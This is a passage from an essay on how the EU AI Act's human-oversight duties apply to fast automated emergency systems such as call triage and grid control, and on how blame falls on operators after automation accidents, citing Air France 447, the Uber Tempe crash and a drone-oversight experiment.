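Two of the Act's high-risk categories matter most in emergencies. One covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritize police, firefighters or medical aid, or triage emergency patients. The other covers safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so a program that isolates infected office computers would generally not count as one.

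These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for the uses that the Act lists, including emergency calls and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

A service that sorts emergency calls should be able to comply, because a dispatcher usually has at least some seconds to hear the caller and overrule the system, as dispatchers in Copenhagen could. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It may be harder to employ enough dispatchers with the skill to overrule the system.

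The grid system is a harder case. On a strict reading, a right to intervene is worthless if nobody can use it within two seconds, so a provider would have to slow the system down or keep it off the market. Slowing it down could cause the blackout the system is meant to prevent. There may also be no safe way to stop it partway, because a grid with half its disconnections complete could be less stable than one with all of them or none.

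Article 14 requires human oversight during the period of use, not a person's approval of every action. That period lasts for years, and an operator can switch the system off between events. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" also allows measures other than a veto over each action. On this reading, the provider can comply by giving the system strict limits, good displays and a way to take it out of service. This reading is probably the more workable one, but no court has had to decide because the duties do not apply yet. A provider that pointed to the stop button alone would have a weak case, since the Act calls for oversight that reduces risk.

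Sterz and colleagues, who analysed a nearly final version of the text, complain that it mixes a specific requirement, the stop button, with vague ones such as understanding the system's limits. They also point out that it requires people to understand the system's output but does not mention its input. This matters in an emergency, when an operator may need to know that the machine's confident diagnosis is based on readings from a broken pressure gauge.

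The Act also covers oversight after the event. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and providers must report serious incidents. The deadline is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. These duties suit fast systems better than the stop button does, because people can meet them however quickly the machine acts.

### Who takes the blame

After an accident, people look for someone who could have prevented it, and they often blame the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that an operator with little control over an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it.

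One of her examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, let the aircraft stall, and it hit the sea just over four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made serious errors, but French investigators found that the copilots' training, which other people had decided, did not include manual handling at that altitude.

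Garmin Autoland's landing in Colorado could have become another example. The Air Current reports that if it had ended badly, investigators and the public would almost certainly have blamed the two pilots for relying on the system, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. Some people condemned them even though the plane landed safely. Pilots who use the emergency parachute on Cirrus aircraft have faced similar criticism when others thought they could have landed normally.

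Experiments suggest that people commonly blame the human more than the machine when both have made mistakes. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported that people reacted this way when they read about crashes in which a human driver and an automated car were both at fault.

One reply to Elish is that some operators have enough control and fail to use it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023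 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had some control, so there was some basis for blaming her. But only she received a criminal punishment, although Uber had given her the sort of watching task that Bainbridge considered beyond human ability.

Courts can also hold managers responsible, not only the operator closest to the accident. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, in 2007. The controller never stood trial. Three years before the verdict, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him.

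Another reply is that operators pay more attention if they have to answer for the result. Sterz and colleagues agree that this can happen, but add that it can backfire. An operator who has to justify every override in a report may let a wrong action go ahead because following the machine is easier to defend.

Whether operators accept responsibility also depends on how much choice they have. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. In each one, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available, depending on the group. It always kept the right one, except in the last situation, where every action led to a crash.

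Participants with a single option made better and faster decisions than the others. After the final crash, they also felt less responsible for it and had less sense that they had caused or understood it. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference to accuracy or to how responsible participants felt. The participants were novices and nobody could get hurt, so professionals might react differently. Still, accuracy improved only when the person had no real choice left, so it is unclear what purpose the person served.

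The participants who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible. If real operators react the same way, a company could have an emergency system that nobody feels responsible for. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might respond by adding a useless second option to make it seem that the operator has a choice, which would make the operator an even better scapegoat.

Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, told The Air Current that his company is asking what information and abilities a person needs before anyone can fairly hold them accountable. For an action that takes two seconds, no display or button could give the operator enough information or ability. Anna Dietrich, the aviation consultant, points out that organisations of people, as well as individuals, can be accountable. Before it switches the system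 on, the grid company could therefore record who set each limit, who approved the tests and who has the authority to withdraw the system, so that investigators do not have to start with whoever was on shift.
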